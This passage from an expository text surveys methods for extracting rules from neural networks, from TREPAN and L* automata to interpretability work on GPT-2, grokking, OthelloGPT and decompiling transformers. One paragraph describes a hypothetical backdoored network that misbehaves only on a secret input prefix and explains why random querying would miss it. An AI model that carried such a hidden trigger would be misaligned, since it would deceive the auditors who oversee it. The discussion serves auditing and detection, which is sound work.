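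In a larger tree, many nodes may be waiting for a test. TREPAN takes the node *n* with the highest value of

reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's estimated fidelity on those inputs. A node that 20 per cent of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 70 per cent, scores 0.06. It goes ahead of a node that 60 per cent reach with a fidelity of 95 per cent, which scores 0.03.

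Craven and Shavlik ran TREPAN on four problems and limited each tree to 15 tests. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree from the data without a network.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein-coding DNA | Congress votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of the C4.5 tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
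| Fidelity of the TREPAN tree | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Tests in the TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Tests in the C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

These results are dated, since the networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units. But they did show that a short tree could match a network's predictions quite closely and predict better than a tree grown from the data alone. TREPAN's tests are harder to read than C4.5's, though, because one test can list several conditions.

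On the promoter data, the tree was only three points less accurate than the network, but the two disagreed on 14.3 per cent of the test cases. Each case had two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, one of them was right. The network was right in about 8.7 per cent of cases and the tree in about 5.7 per cent. The network was wrong in 9.4 per cent of cases overall, so the tree repeated only about 40 per cent of its mistakes. Towell and Shavlik's rules had the same weakness.

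TREPAN can also make up unrealistic inputs. It estimates from the training data how often each value occurs, but it draws each feature's value separately. In a medical dataset, this could produce a patient who is both male and pregnant, and the tree might use one of its 15 tests on such impossible cases.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

TREPAN stops when each branch is fairly certain or it runs out of tests. Dana Angluin's theory of exact learning, from the 1980s, is stricter and requires a description that matches the target on every input. The learning program may use two kinds of question. A membership query gives one input and gets its label. An equivalence query presents a complete hypothesis, and the reply either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the target differ.

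Angluin's L\* algorithm uses these queries to learn finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. For example, the target might accept every string of 0s and 1s that doesn't contain 000.

L\* begins with membership queries about the empty string, "0" and "1". The target accepts all three, so L\* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "000". The target accepts the string formed by adding "00" to the empty string but rejects the one formed by adding "00" to "0", so the automaton needs a separate state for having just read a 0. The new hypothesis still accepts "000", and the same counterexample leads L\* to the remaining states.

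| State | After a 0, go to | After a 1, go to | Accept a string that ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zeros just before | One zero | No zeros | Yes |
| One zero | Two zeros | No zeros | Yes |
| Two zeros | Failed | No zeros | Yes |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

This is a rule table, and a complete one. It covers strings of every length, although L\* has tried only a few short ones.

A trained network can easily answer membership queries, because running it on an input gives the label. It can't answer an equivalence query, because that would require comparing it with the proposed rule on every possible input. There are infinitely many strings, and most networks that take other kinds of input also have too many to check. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls equivalence queries "almost always infeasible" for practical systems and describes the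 usual substitute, which is to try random inputs and look for a disagreement.

If a hypothesis disagrees with the network on a share ε of inputs, the probability that none of *m* random inputs reveals the disagreement is (1 − ε)^*m*. With ε at 1 per cent and 300 inputs, this is about 5 per cent. A hypothesis that passes this test is therefore only "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a standard that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the random ones. If the network goes wrong on one input in a million, 300 random inputs will almost certainly include none of these errors.

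### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better way to look for counterexamples. A recurrent network processes a string one symbol at a time, updating a list of numbers, its internal state, after each one. Their program sorts these internal states into groups and builds a second automaton from the groups. If one automaton accepts a string that the other rejects, the program runs the string through the network to see which automaton matches it. If L\*'s automaton doesn't match, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and the program splits a group.

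The method uses the network's activations, so it is not purely pedagogical. It also does not guarantee that the final automaton matches the network, since both automata could be wrong in the same way. But the final automaton contains only states that some actual input required.

Weiss and colleagues first tried seven small benchmark languages, including the language without 000. The program recovered the correct automaton from each language's network in under two seconds. They then trained networks on random languages whose automata had ten states. With extraction limited to 30 seconds, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 per cent of test strings, even when the strings were 1,000 letters long.

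Balanced parentheses were harder to recover. Two networks had classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. With random sampling, L\* learned the rule only for parentheses nested two or three deep, because random strings are rarely balanced. With counterexamples from Weiss and colleagues' method, it learned the rule to a depth of eight. One of these counterexamples was an unbalanced string that a network wrongly accepted. An automaton has a fixed number of states, so even if a network had learned the general rule that parentheses must balance, the automaton could express it only up to a limited depth.

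One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the program found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It would therefore have been wrong to list "an address must contain @" among the network's beliefs on the strength of its test results. Weiss and colleagues couldn't supply the correct entry either. After about three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time.

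Later work applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) recovered an automaton for the language of strings that don't contain 000 from a small transformer. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) used an extension of L\* and obtained small, faithful automata when the transformer had learned its language. It also found that a transformer could get a perfect score on a common accuracy measure despite having learned the wrong language. These transformers were trained on artificial strings, and a small automaton is unlikely to describe a model of English.

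### Rules about occupation and gender

For models of English, a more modest aim is to extract rules about one narrow subject. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues did this in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (2023) for two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, which are models that fill in a missing word. Their sentences followed the template "[blank] was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]", with five periods, nine continents and ten occupations. For a membership query, the program selected a description that included a gender and counted the answer as "yes" if the model ranked the matching pronoun ("he" or "she") above the other.

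It looked for Horn rules, which have any number of conditions but only one conclusion. The conclusion can also be that the conditions never occur together. MYCIN-style rules have this form, but Horn rules can't express alternatives, and Angluin's original algorithm for learning them may run forever on a target that needs alternatives. Suppose that on weekdays Ann is either in her office or at home. The algorithm learns that a weekday with Ann in neither place is impossible, and adds "if it is a weekday, Ann is in her office" and "if it is a weekday, Ann is at home". It removes the first rule when it sees a weekday with Ann at home, and the second when it sees one with Ann in her office. It is then back where it started and can be given the same counterexample again.

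Blum and colleagues' version keeps the accepted cases. When they show that no Horn rule could exclude a rejected case, the algorithm records that case separately and continues. At the end, it returns the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that follow from the model's answers. In the example, the envelope contains no rules about weekdays.

They replaced each equivalence query with a batch of random descriptions, allowed at most 50, 100 or 200 such queries, and ran each setting ten times. With a limit of 200 queries, the rules included these:

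| Model | Rule | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| All four | No nurse is male | 10 of 10 |
| All four | No mathematician is female | 10 of 10 |
| BERT-large | If a lawyer is female, she was born in Australia | 10 of 10 |
| BERT-base | No dancer from South America is male | 8 of 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | No singer born between 1951 and 1970 is male | 8 of 10 |

All four models also yielded "no priest is female", "no footballer is female" and "no banker is female" in every run. The direction of these biases was expected, because Blum and colleagues had chosen ten occupations for which an earlier test had found a clear bias. The method added the detail about places and periods.

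The rules in the table record which pronoun the models scored higher in one sentence, not what the models believe about the world. BERT-large presumably doesn't believe that women lawyers come from Australia. The strict wording of the rules also hides how strong each preference is. For a male nurse born in Germany in 1905, one model gave "she" a probability of 0.79 and "he" 0.07, but probabilities of 0.44 and 0.42 would have counted the same way. Blum and colleagues also cite evidence that changing a template's tense can change the link between gender and occupation, so another sentence might have produced other rules.

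The problem was also small enough to solve by brute force. The template gives 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 sentences, counting "unknown" as an option for each attribute. A program could have tried all of them and answered every equivalence query exactly, whereas a single run with 200 sampled queries took 12 to 16 hours. Query learning is worth this trouble only when there are too many inputs to list.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, returned to the same four models with TREPAC, a relative of TREPAN with a probabilistic guarantee of how closely the tree matches the model. They calculated how many random sentences the program must label so that, with 90 per cent confidence, the tree agrees with the model on at least 80 per cent of sentences. The number was between 124 and 546, depending on the size of the tree and how many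 errors they tolerated. The most frequent rule was again that nurses are female.

Craven and Shavlik could only measure fidelity on a test set, so a guarantee is progress. But this one is loose, because a tree could meet it and still be wrong about one sentence in five. The proof also assumes that some tree of the permitted size matches the model perfectly, which is doubtful for a tree with three tests. This template had only 360 sentences, so some of the samples were larger than the whole set.

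### Questioning newer models

More recent models can answer questions about general statements, so a program doesn't have to work through individual cases. *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs* (Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi, 2024) tested GPT and other models on statements from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how categories relate. *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, 2025) then built a full query learner for openly available models. Its membership queries are questions such as "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?" More complex queries combine conditions, such as whether a carnivore is an animal that eats meat.

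For an equivalence query, the program generates random statements, has the model label them true or false, and looks for labels that conflict with its hypothesis. It uses ln(*A*^*n*/δ)/ε random statements, where *n* is the number of statements in the ontology, *A* is the number of possible statements of the permitted forms, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. If *n* is 10 and *A* is 1,000, the query requires 357 questions.

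Language models are poorly suited to a learning algorithm that relies on consistent answers. Some models tended to answer "true" whenever a question was long, so the program shortens questions and splits them where it can. A model may answer the same question differently the next time, so the program keeps the first answer. A model may also answer "true" to "every A is a B" and "every B is a C" but "false" to "every A is a C", in which case the program records the last statement as true anyway.

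These repairs are reasonable if the aim is to build a good ontology, and Magnini and colleagues judged their results against ontologies written by human experts. For a list of the model's own beliefs, the repairs are a problem because the finished table would hide the obvious consequences that the model denied. A model that denies them lacks the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require, and an auditor would want them on a separate list. Asking a model whether a general statement is true also differs from observing how it handles cases, since it could accept "nurses can be men" and still fill in "she" every time. Other researchers have used prompts on a far larger scale to collect the facts that a model asserts.

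### What the answers leave open

Questioning the network is often the only option, because many companies let customers use a model without giving them its weights. TREPAN's designers pointed out that it could also describe systems other than neural networks, and the 2024 tests on GPT needed only its replies. However, rules recovered from a commercial product may reflect the company's prompt as well as the network.

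Even perfect answers don't show how the system produced them. A lookup table with eight entries would give the same yes-or-no predictions as Ann's network, so a program that could only query them would extract the same rule about Fridays from both. For the same reason, querying can't show whether a rule was built in or learned, as with the two sibling networks whose outputs were identical.

Untested inputs are a more serious gap for safety. Suppose a network behaves normally unless its input begins with a particular ten-letter sequence. There are about 141 trillion such sequences, so a program that tried a billion at random would have roughly a 1 in 141,000 chance of finding the right one. If it failed, the rule table would match the network on every tested input but omit the rule an auditor most needed. A search through the weights could in principle find that rule, but only if such a search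 is feasible on a network of that size.

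## Finding the rules inside transformer language models

Searching the weights for every combination of inputs that activates a unit is practical when the unit has four inputs. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, with about 124 million weights, but many of its units have 768 inputs, far too many for this search. Researchers studying the internals of such models therefore describe them in terms of features or study one narrow task at a time.

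GPT-2 small is a transformer that keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input. Twelve layers update these lists in turn. In each layer, attention first carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's list separately. A rule that relates words in different parts of a text has to involve attention, because only attention combines information from different tokens.

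### What an attention head computes

The attention in each layer of GPT-2 small consists of 12 heads that work side by side. For the current token, a head calculates a score for every token so far, including the current one, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far

The head's output is the sum of the tokens' contributions, weighted by these shares. Different sets of weights determine the scores and the contributions, so a token can get a large share and still contribute little.

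Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, rewrite this calculation in terms of pairs of features. One sparse autoencoder expresses the activations that enter the head as a sum of features, such as "Canadian city". Another does the same for the head's output, where a feature might make "English" more likely as the next word. Let *f*ₖ(*i*) be the activation of feature *k* at token *i*. Then

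score of *i* = sum of *f*_q(current token) × *f*ₖ(*i*) × attention(*q*, *k*), over all pairs of features *q* and *k*

output feature = sum of (share of *i*) × *f*ₖ(*i*) × value(*k*), over all tokens *i* and features *k*, or 0 if the sum is negative

Here attention(*q*, *k*) measures how strongly feature *q* on the current token directs attention to tokens with feature *k*, and value(*k*) measures how much feature *k* raises or lowers the output feature. Friedman and colleagues calculate both numbers from the weights and the features, without running any text through the model. They leave out any part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce.

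### Skip-grams, absences and counts

Suppose that in the text "The mayor of Vancouver speaks", the attention number for "speaks" and "Canadian city" is 3, and "Canadian city" has a value of 2 for the output feature that promotes "English". All other numbers are 0, and every active feature has an activation of 1. Vancouver contributes e³ = 20.1 to the total and the other four words contribute 1 each, so Vancouver's share is 20.1/24.1, or 0.83. The output feature's activation is therefore 0.83 × 2, or about 1.7. We can write this as "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", where the dots allow any words in between. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule.

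Now suppose Montreal, where most people speak French, has a feature of its own. Its attention number with "speaks" is 4 and its value is −1. For simplicity, we assume Montreal doesn't also activate "Canadian city". In the text "In Vancouver the mayor of Montreal speaks", Montreal gets 0.69 of the attention and Vancouver's share falls to 0.25. The sum is slightly below zero, so the output feature is inactive. This is an absence rule, because Vancouver promotes "English" only if Montreal is absent.

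If the text mentions Vancouver twice and Montreal once, the sum is positive again and the output feature is active. The result depends on how often each city occurs, so this is a counting rule.

Examining the weights can reveal the exception for Montreal, but a description based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly would probably miss it, because those texts won't include any in which Montreal suppressed the feature.

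### A hundred rules for each feature

The autoencoder for the head's input has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 input features with the highest values and, for each of these, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention numbers. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two numbers or by estimating from sample text how much each pair affected the output feature. The top pairs, joined by "or", form the output feature's description.

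Friedman and colleagues tested these descriptions on 100 random features from each of the model's 144 heads. For each feature, they checked whether its skip-gram rules could distinguish the texts that activated it most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it. Around 100 rules described most features well. In later layers, the fit was generally worse and features needed more rules. They suggest this could be due to the autoencoders' features.

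Some features are much simpler. One in the first layer is active on "then" in sentences that begin with "If", and a single rule explains most of its behaviour. Another responds to text about cars, and describing it takes a longer list of word pairs, such as "vehicle" followed by "sober" or "cruise".

The test was fairly easy. A random text seldom comes close to matching a rule, so the rules had few chances to give false alarms, and the test left out texts that activated a feature only weakly. The combined descriptions are also long. Each head's output autoencoder has 2,048 features, so at 100 rules per feature, a table for all 144 heads would have about 29 million rules, nearly a quarter of the number of weights in the model.

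For absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took each feature's strongest skip-gram pair and looked for a distractor, meaning another feature that attracted more attention and had a negative value. They put the share of first-layer features with a distractor at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another, and the share rises in later layers. For example, one feature is active on "com" after "://" at the end of web addresses, but "twitter" suppresses it. The attention number for "twitter" is 0.097 and its value is −0.007, while "://" has an attention number of 0.079 and a value of 0.119. So "twitter" has little direct negative effect on the feature and suppresses it mainly by taking attention away from "://".

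Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues added copies of the distractor to the start of such texts, and each copy lowered the feature's activation further. They also found a few counting rules, including a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

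Even 29 million rules would leave out the feed-forward part of each layer, which contains about two-thirds of the layer's weights in GPT-2 small. In the first layer, a rule's conditions can be actual words, but the input features of later layers depend on earlier feed-forward computations, so a description that ignores those is only approximate. Meng and colleagues edited a feed-forward layer when they made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so a table of attention rules may omit many of the facts a reader would look for.

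The rules also end in an output feature that the method doesn't formally describe. Somebody has to establish separately that the feature promotes "English" and check that it isn't equally common in an untrained copy of the model. Friedman and colleagues also don't yet describe how heads work together or how one layer's rules feed into the next.

### A complete rule for one task

Researchers have recovered complete rules from transformers that learned only one task. A common task is modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero after a fixed number, much as three hours after ten on a clock is one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 230,000 weights to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but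 still failed on the others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places each number on a circle, so that *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and the attention and feed-forward layers combine those of the two numbers using the school formula

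cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching formula for the sine. For every possible answer *c*, the network then calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other.

With a single value of *k*, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

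Several tests support this account. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, and when Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the formula's, the predictions improved slightly. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes an even simpler network for which one can derive, on paper, weights that solve the task.

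This result is close to ideal for rule extraction, because one line of trigonometry replaces a table of 12,769 answers and describes the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. But the researchers knew in advance which function the network was computing, and they had trained it only on that function.

### Two ways to add on a circle

A network can add correctly without using this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the clock. Another, whose attention they fixed so it couldn't vary with the input, used a different method, which they call the pizza.

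We can follow the pizza method on an ordinary clock face by finding the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers being added. The midpoint for 12 and 1 lies towards half past twelve, and the midpoint for 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, towards half past six. Both pairs add up to 1 on a clock, and their midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as are those of all other pairs that add up to 1, such as 10 and 3. The network can therefore get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is on, or in Zhong and colleagues' image, which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

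The method fails when two numbers are exactly opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite when there are 59 of them, but some pairs come close. The scores for an answer *c* reflect this:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

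The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so a pizza network's scores are lower when the numbers are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues used this to identify the method. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. One circle gave the right answer for only 33 per cent of pairs, but three circles together gave it for 91 per cent, because each failed on different pairs. Small changes to the design could switch a network from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others used more complicated methods.

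If a clock network and a pizza network both answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, questioning them will produce the same rule table. On a dispositional account, they have the same belief about sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the internal steps, so the two networks would need different entries. Whether the entries differ also depends on how abstractly one describes the steps, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are versions of one more general method. The more detailed description is useful for altering or compressing a network, because damage to a pizza network would probably affect nearly opposite numbers first.

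### Many partial rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of these models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. They describe Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, in the most detail. A few of its attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 units in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

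Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose other units favour even answers, answers that end in 3 or 8, and answers below 165. Each pattern fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and contrast it with a general algorithm and with memorising every sum.

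They matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one type of heuristic. This figure is somewhat generous, because a unit counted as a match if the inputs that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the heuristic covered. Switching units off gave better evidence. Removing all the units of one type reduced accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems.

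When the model made a mistake, the relevant heuristics were usually present but together gave the right answer slightly too little support. An entry such as "the model has learned to subtract" would therefore be misleading, because readers would expect the model to succeed on problems where the heuristics fail. An accurate list would contain hundreds of rules such as "if the answer is between 150 and 180, favour the numbers in that range".

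Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-70B. Llama3-70B has 70 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small, and is the largest model in any of these studies, but the analysis covered only a small part of what it can do. In these models, every number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) is a single token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that receives numbers digit by digit might use something closer to the method children learn at school. They also cite evidence that language models use periodic features for addition, like those in Nanda and colleagues' network, but regard these as only part of the mechanism.

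The same pattern appears in OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million weights that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello with over 99 per cent accuracy. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own. Although this is one short rule, Lin and colleagues found that many of the network's units apply separate rules to particular squares and directions. For instance, one unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and updates the network's record of who owns the discs on B4, C4 and D4.

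Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such units. For each unit, they trained a decision tree, at most four tests deep, to predict its activation from the board, the last move and the discs that move flipped. The branches that lead to high activations become rules, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine", which describes a legal diagonal move to C0. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 units.

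They then switched off the units for one way a move to a square can be legal, and tested one set of positions where the move was legal in that way and another where it was legal in a different way. With the squares around the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the first set and 0.76 per cent of the second. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the trees identified the right units. But in over 92 per cent of the first set, where the move should have disappeared, it kept at least 1 per cent of its original probability, so other parts of the network must also represent that it is legal.

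These partial rules suit a rule table better than the trigonometric method does, because they are already if-then rules. The trouble is that there are many of them, and whoever writes the table may be tempted to replace them with the one general rule they approximate.

### Turning trained networks into programs

Some rules are easier to write as a computer program than as a table. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that converts a trained recurrent network into Python code. MIPS first turns the network's internal states into whole numbers, so that the network becomes a machine with a finite number of states. It then searches for a logical or arithmetical formula that describes how the machine moves between those states. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which wrote programs without access to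 a trained network, solved 30.

Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes two ways researchers have used such programs. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformers, and Friedman and others trained transformers under restrictions that let them convert the trained models into readable programs.

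In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) train transformers in the ordinary way, then translate each one's weights into an equivalent program, which can be enormous. They then remove every part of the program that makes little difference to the output and try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as checking whether tokens are equal. The translation is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace the step in each layer that rescales the activations.

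For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the first translation has 16,201,616 lines, while the final program has three, which count the letters and choose the most common one. A one-layer network for the same task starts with 56 lines and ends with an equivalent three-line program.

A slightly longer program copies strings with no repeated letters. Each position first records the letter before it. To continue the copy, the program finds the position whose recorded letter matches the current one and outputs the letter there. If the string is "k q t" and the copy so far is "k", the position that has recorded "k" contains "q", so the program outputs "q" next. Researchers have found attention heads, called induction heads, that do the same in real language models.

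Huang and colleagues tested the method on small transformers, mostly with one to four layers, trained on strings of up to 50 tokens. Only some of these networks still worked on strings of up to 150 tokens. They counted the method as successful if a short program gave the same predictions as the network, at every position that mattered, for at least 90 per cent of inputs.

| | Networks that worked on longer strings | Converted | Networks that did not | Converted |
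|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues regard the failures on the right of the table as informative, because a network that can't handle longer strings has probably not learned a short program. That is plausible, but it means the method works best on networks that have learned their task properly, and an auditor would often be more worried about those that haven't. The 90 per cent threshold also allows a program to differ from its network on one input in ten.

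For some artificial languages, the program is a set of n-gram rules, which predict the next token from the last few. In one language, strings consist of some *a*s, then some *b*s, and so on up to *e*. The network had learned that *a* or *b* can follow *a*, *b* or *c* can follow *b*, and so on, and this short list is complete.

N-gram rules can approximate a model of English too. After "United States of", for example, the next word is nearly always "America". But GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 127 trillion possible three-token sequences. Most never occur, yet a longer text will soon contain sequences that no rule covers. Unlike skip-gram rules, n-gram rules also can't use a Canadian city mentioned 20 words earlier. We should therefore treat n-gram rules that match a language model well as a description of its easier predictions. Huang and colleagues think a simple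 program is unlikely to express a whole language model, though the model might contain readable programs for individual tasks.

### Making the weights easier to separate

Another approach, following Friedman's restricted transformers, is to train networks whose rules are easier to find. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each unit depends on only a few others. This could make a subset search practical again, since a unit with 768 on/off inputs but only four nonzero weights has just 16 input combinations that matter. However, a network with so few connections generally performs worse than an unrestricted one of the same size. The approach also doesn't explain models already trained in the usual way.

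Parameter decomposition leaves the trained model as it is and splits its weights into a sum of simpler pieces. The aim is to find pieces such that the model needs only a few of them for any particular input. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and the weights 3 and 1 in its first row and 1 and 3 in its second. We can split this table into two:

| | Original weights | First piece | Second piece |
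|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

If the input is (1, 1), the first piece alone gives the correct output, (4, 4), because the second contributes nothing. If the input is (1, −1), only the second piece contributes. Each piece therefore handles a different kind of input, although both affect all four weights. An input of (1, 0) needs both pieces, so the split is useful only if most inputs in practice are of the first two kinds.

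Although a piece of this sort is spread over every weight, it could be the separate cause that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not find in their networks. Researchers would still have to show that each piece found in a large model corresponds to a single belief, and then put that belief into words.

### Units as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, use a philosophical theory of reasons for belief to interpret hidden units, such as those in Wilhelm and colleagues' conditionals. They choose a set of situations, such as 1,024 images with their correct labels, and record a unit's activation in each one. This list of activations is the unit's reasons vector.

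In this theory, a reason changes how probable each situation is. The method multiplies the initial probability of each situation by e^(activation) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the unit supports a proposition *A* is then

½ log (odds of *A* afterwards / odds of *A* before)

Suppose four past visits to Ann's office are equally probable, and a unit's activations on them are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Ann was out on only the first two visits. The unit raises the odds that she is out from 1 to (7.39 + 2.72)/(1 + 1), or about 5.05, so it supports "Ann is out" with a strength of 0.81 and "Ann is in" with a strength of −0.81. The same unit can have a strength for any number of other propositions, which suits networks where one unit contributes to several concepts. To interpret a group of units, we add their vectors.

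Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a small image network that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, they changed the activations of the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against it. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from giving that digit as its answer. Making the network switch to a particular digit was harder and worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

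They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. Among the activations it passes from layer to layer, they identified those that most strongly supported classifying a film review as positive or negative. Changing ten of these activations in the last layer flipped the model's classification of 97.9 per cent of the positive reviews it had classified correctly, and 98.6 per cent of the negative ones. The changes were drastic, however. To flip a negative classification, they set each of five activations to its average minus seven times its current value. Changing activations less related to sentiment by that much might also flip the classification.

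The method requires no extra training, only running the model on the chosen situations, so it takes less compute than a sparse autoencoder and is easier to apply to a large model. But a strength is a statistical link between a unit's activation and a proposition in a particular sample. If it had rained on those four visits only when Ann was out, the unit would support "it is raining" as strongly as "Ann is out." The researcher also has to supply the propositions, so the method can't reveal that a unit responds to something nobody thought to test.

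## Listing the facts a language model asserts

In most tests of the facts a language model has learned, including Hornischer and Leitgeb's method, the researcher supplies the propositions. Alternatively, a program can get them from the model by asking for facts about one subject, then about each person, place or thing the answer mentions, and so on. The largest tables built this way have about 100 million entries and are the most literal attempt so far to write down what a model has learned.

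### From filling blanks to following links

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, an early and influential test of factual knowledge. LAMA uses facts that people had already collected, many of them as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Einstein, place of birth, Ulm). A template turns this triple into "Einstein was born in ___", and the model ranks every word in a fixed vocabulary by how well it fills the blank. The higher the model ranks "Ulm", the higher its score.

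A high rank turned out to be weak evidence of belief. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two versions of the test, one that adds a negation to each statement and one that puts a wrong word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that such additions sharply reduced BERT's accuracy, and that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording.

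BERT is far behind current models, so those results may not hold for them. A more lasting objection is that LAMA can only detect facts its designers already had. *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi, 2021) joined a model's answers into a graph of linked facts, but still took its questions from LAMA. In 2023 Cohen and colleagues replaced the fixed questions with LMCRAWL, a program that has the model propose relations for a starting subject, then objects for each relation. It went only two steps from its starting point and collected about 70 triples per subject on average.

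### How GPTKB builds its table

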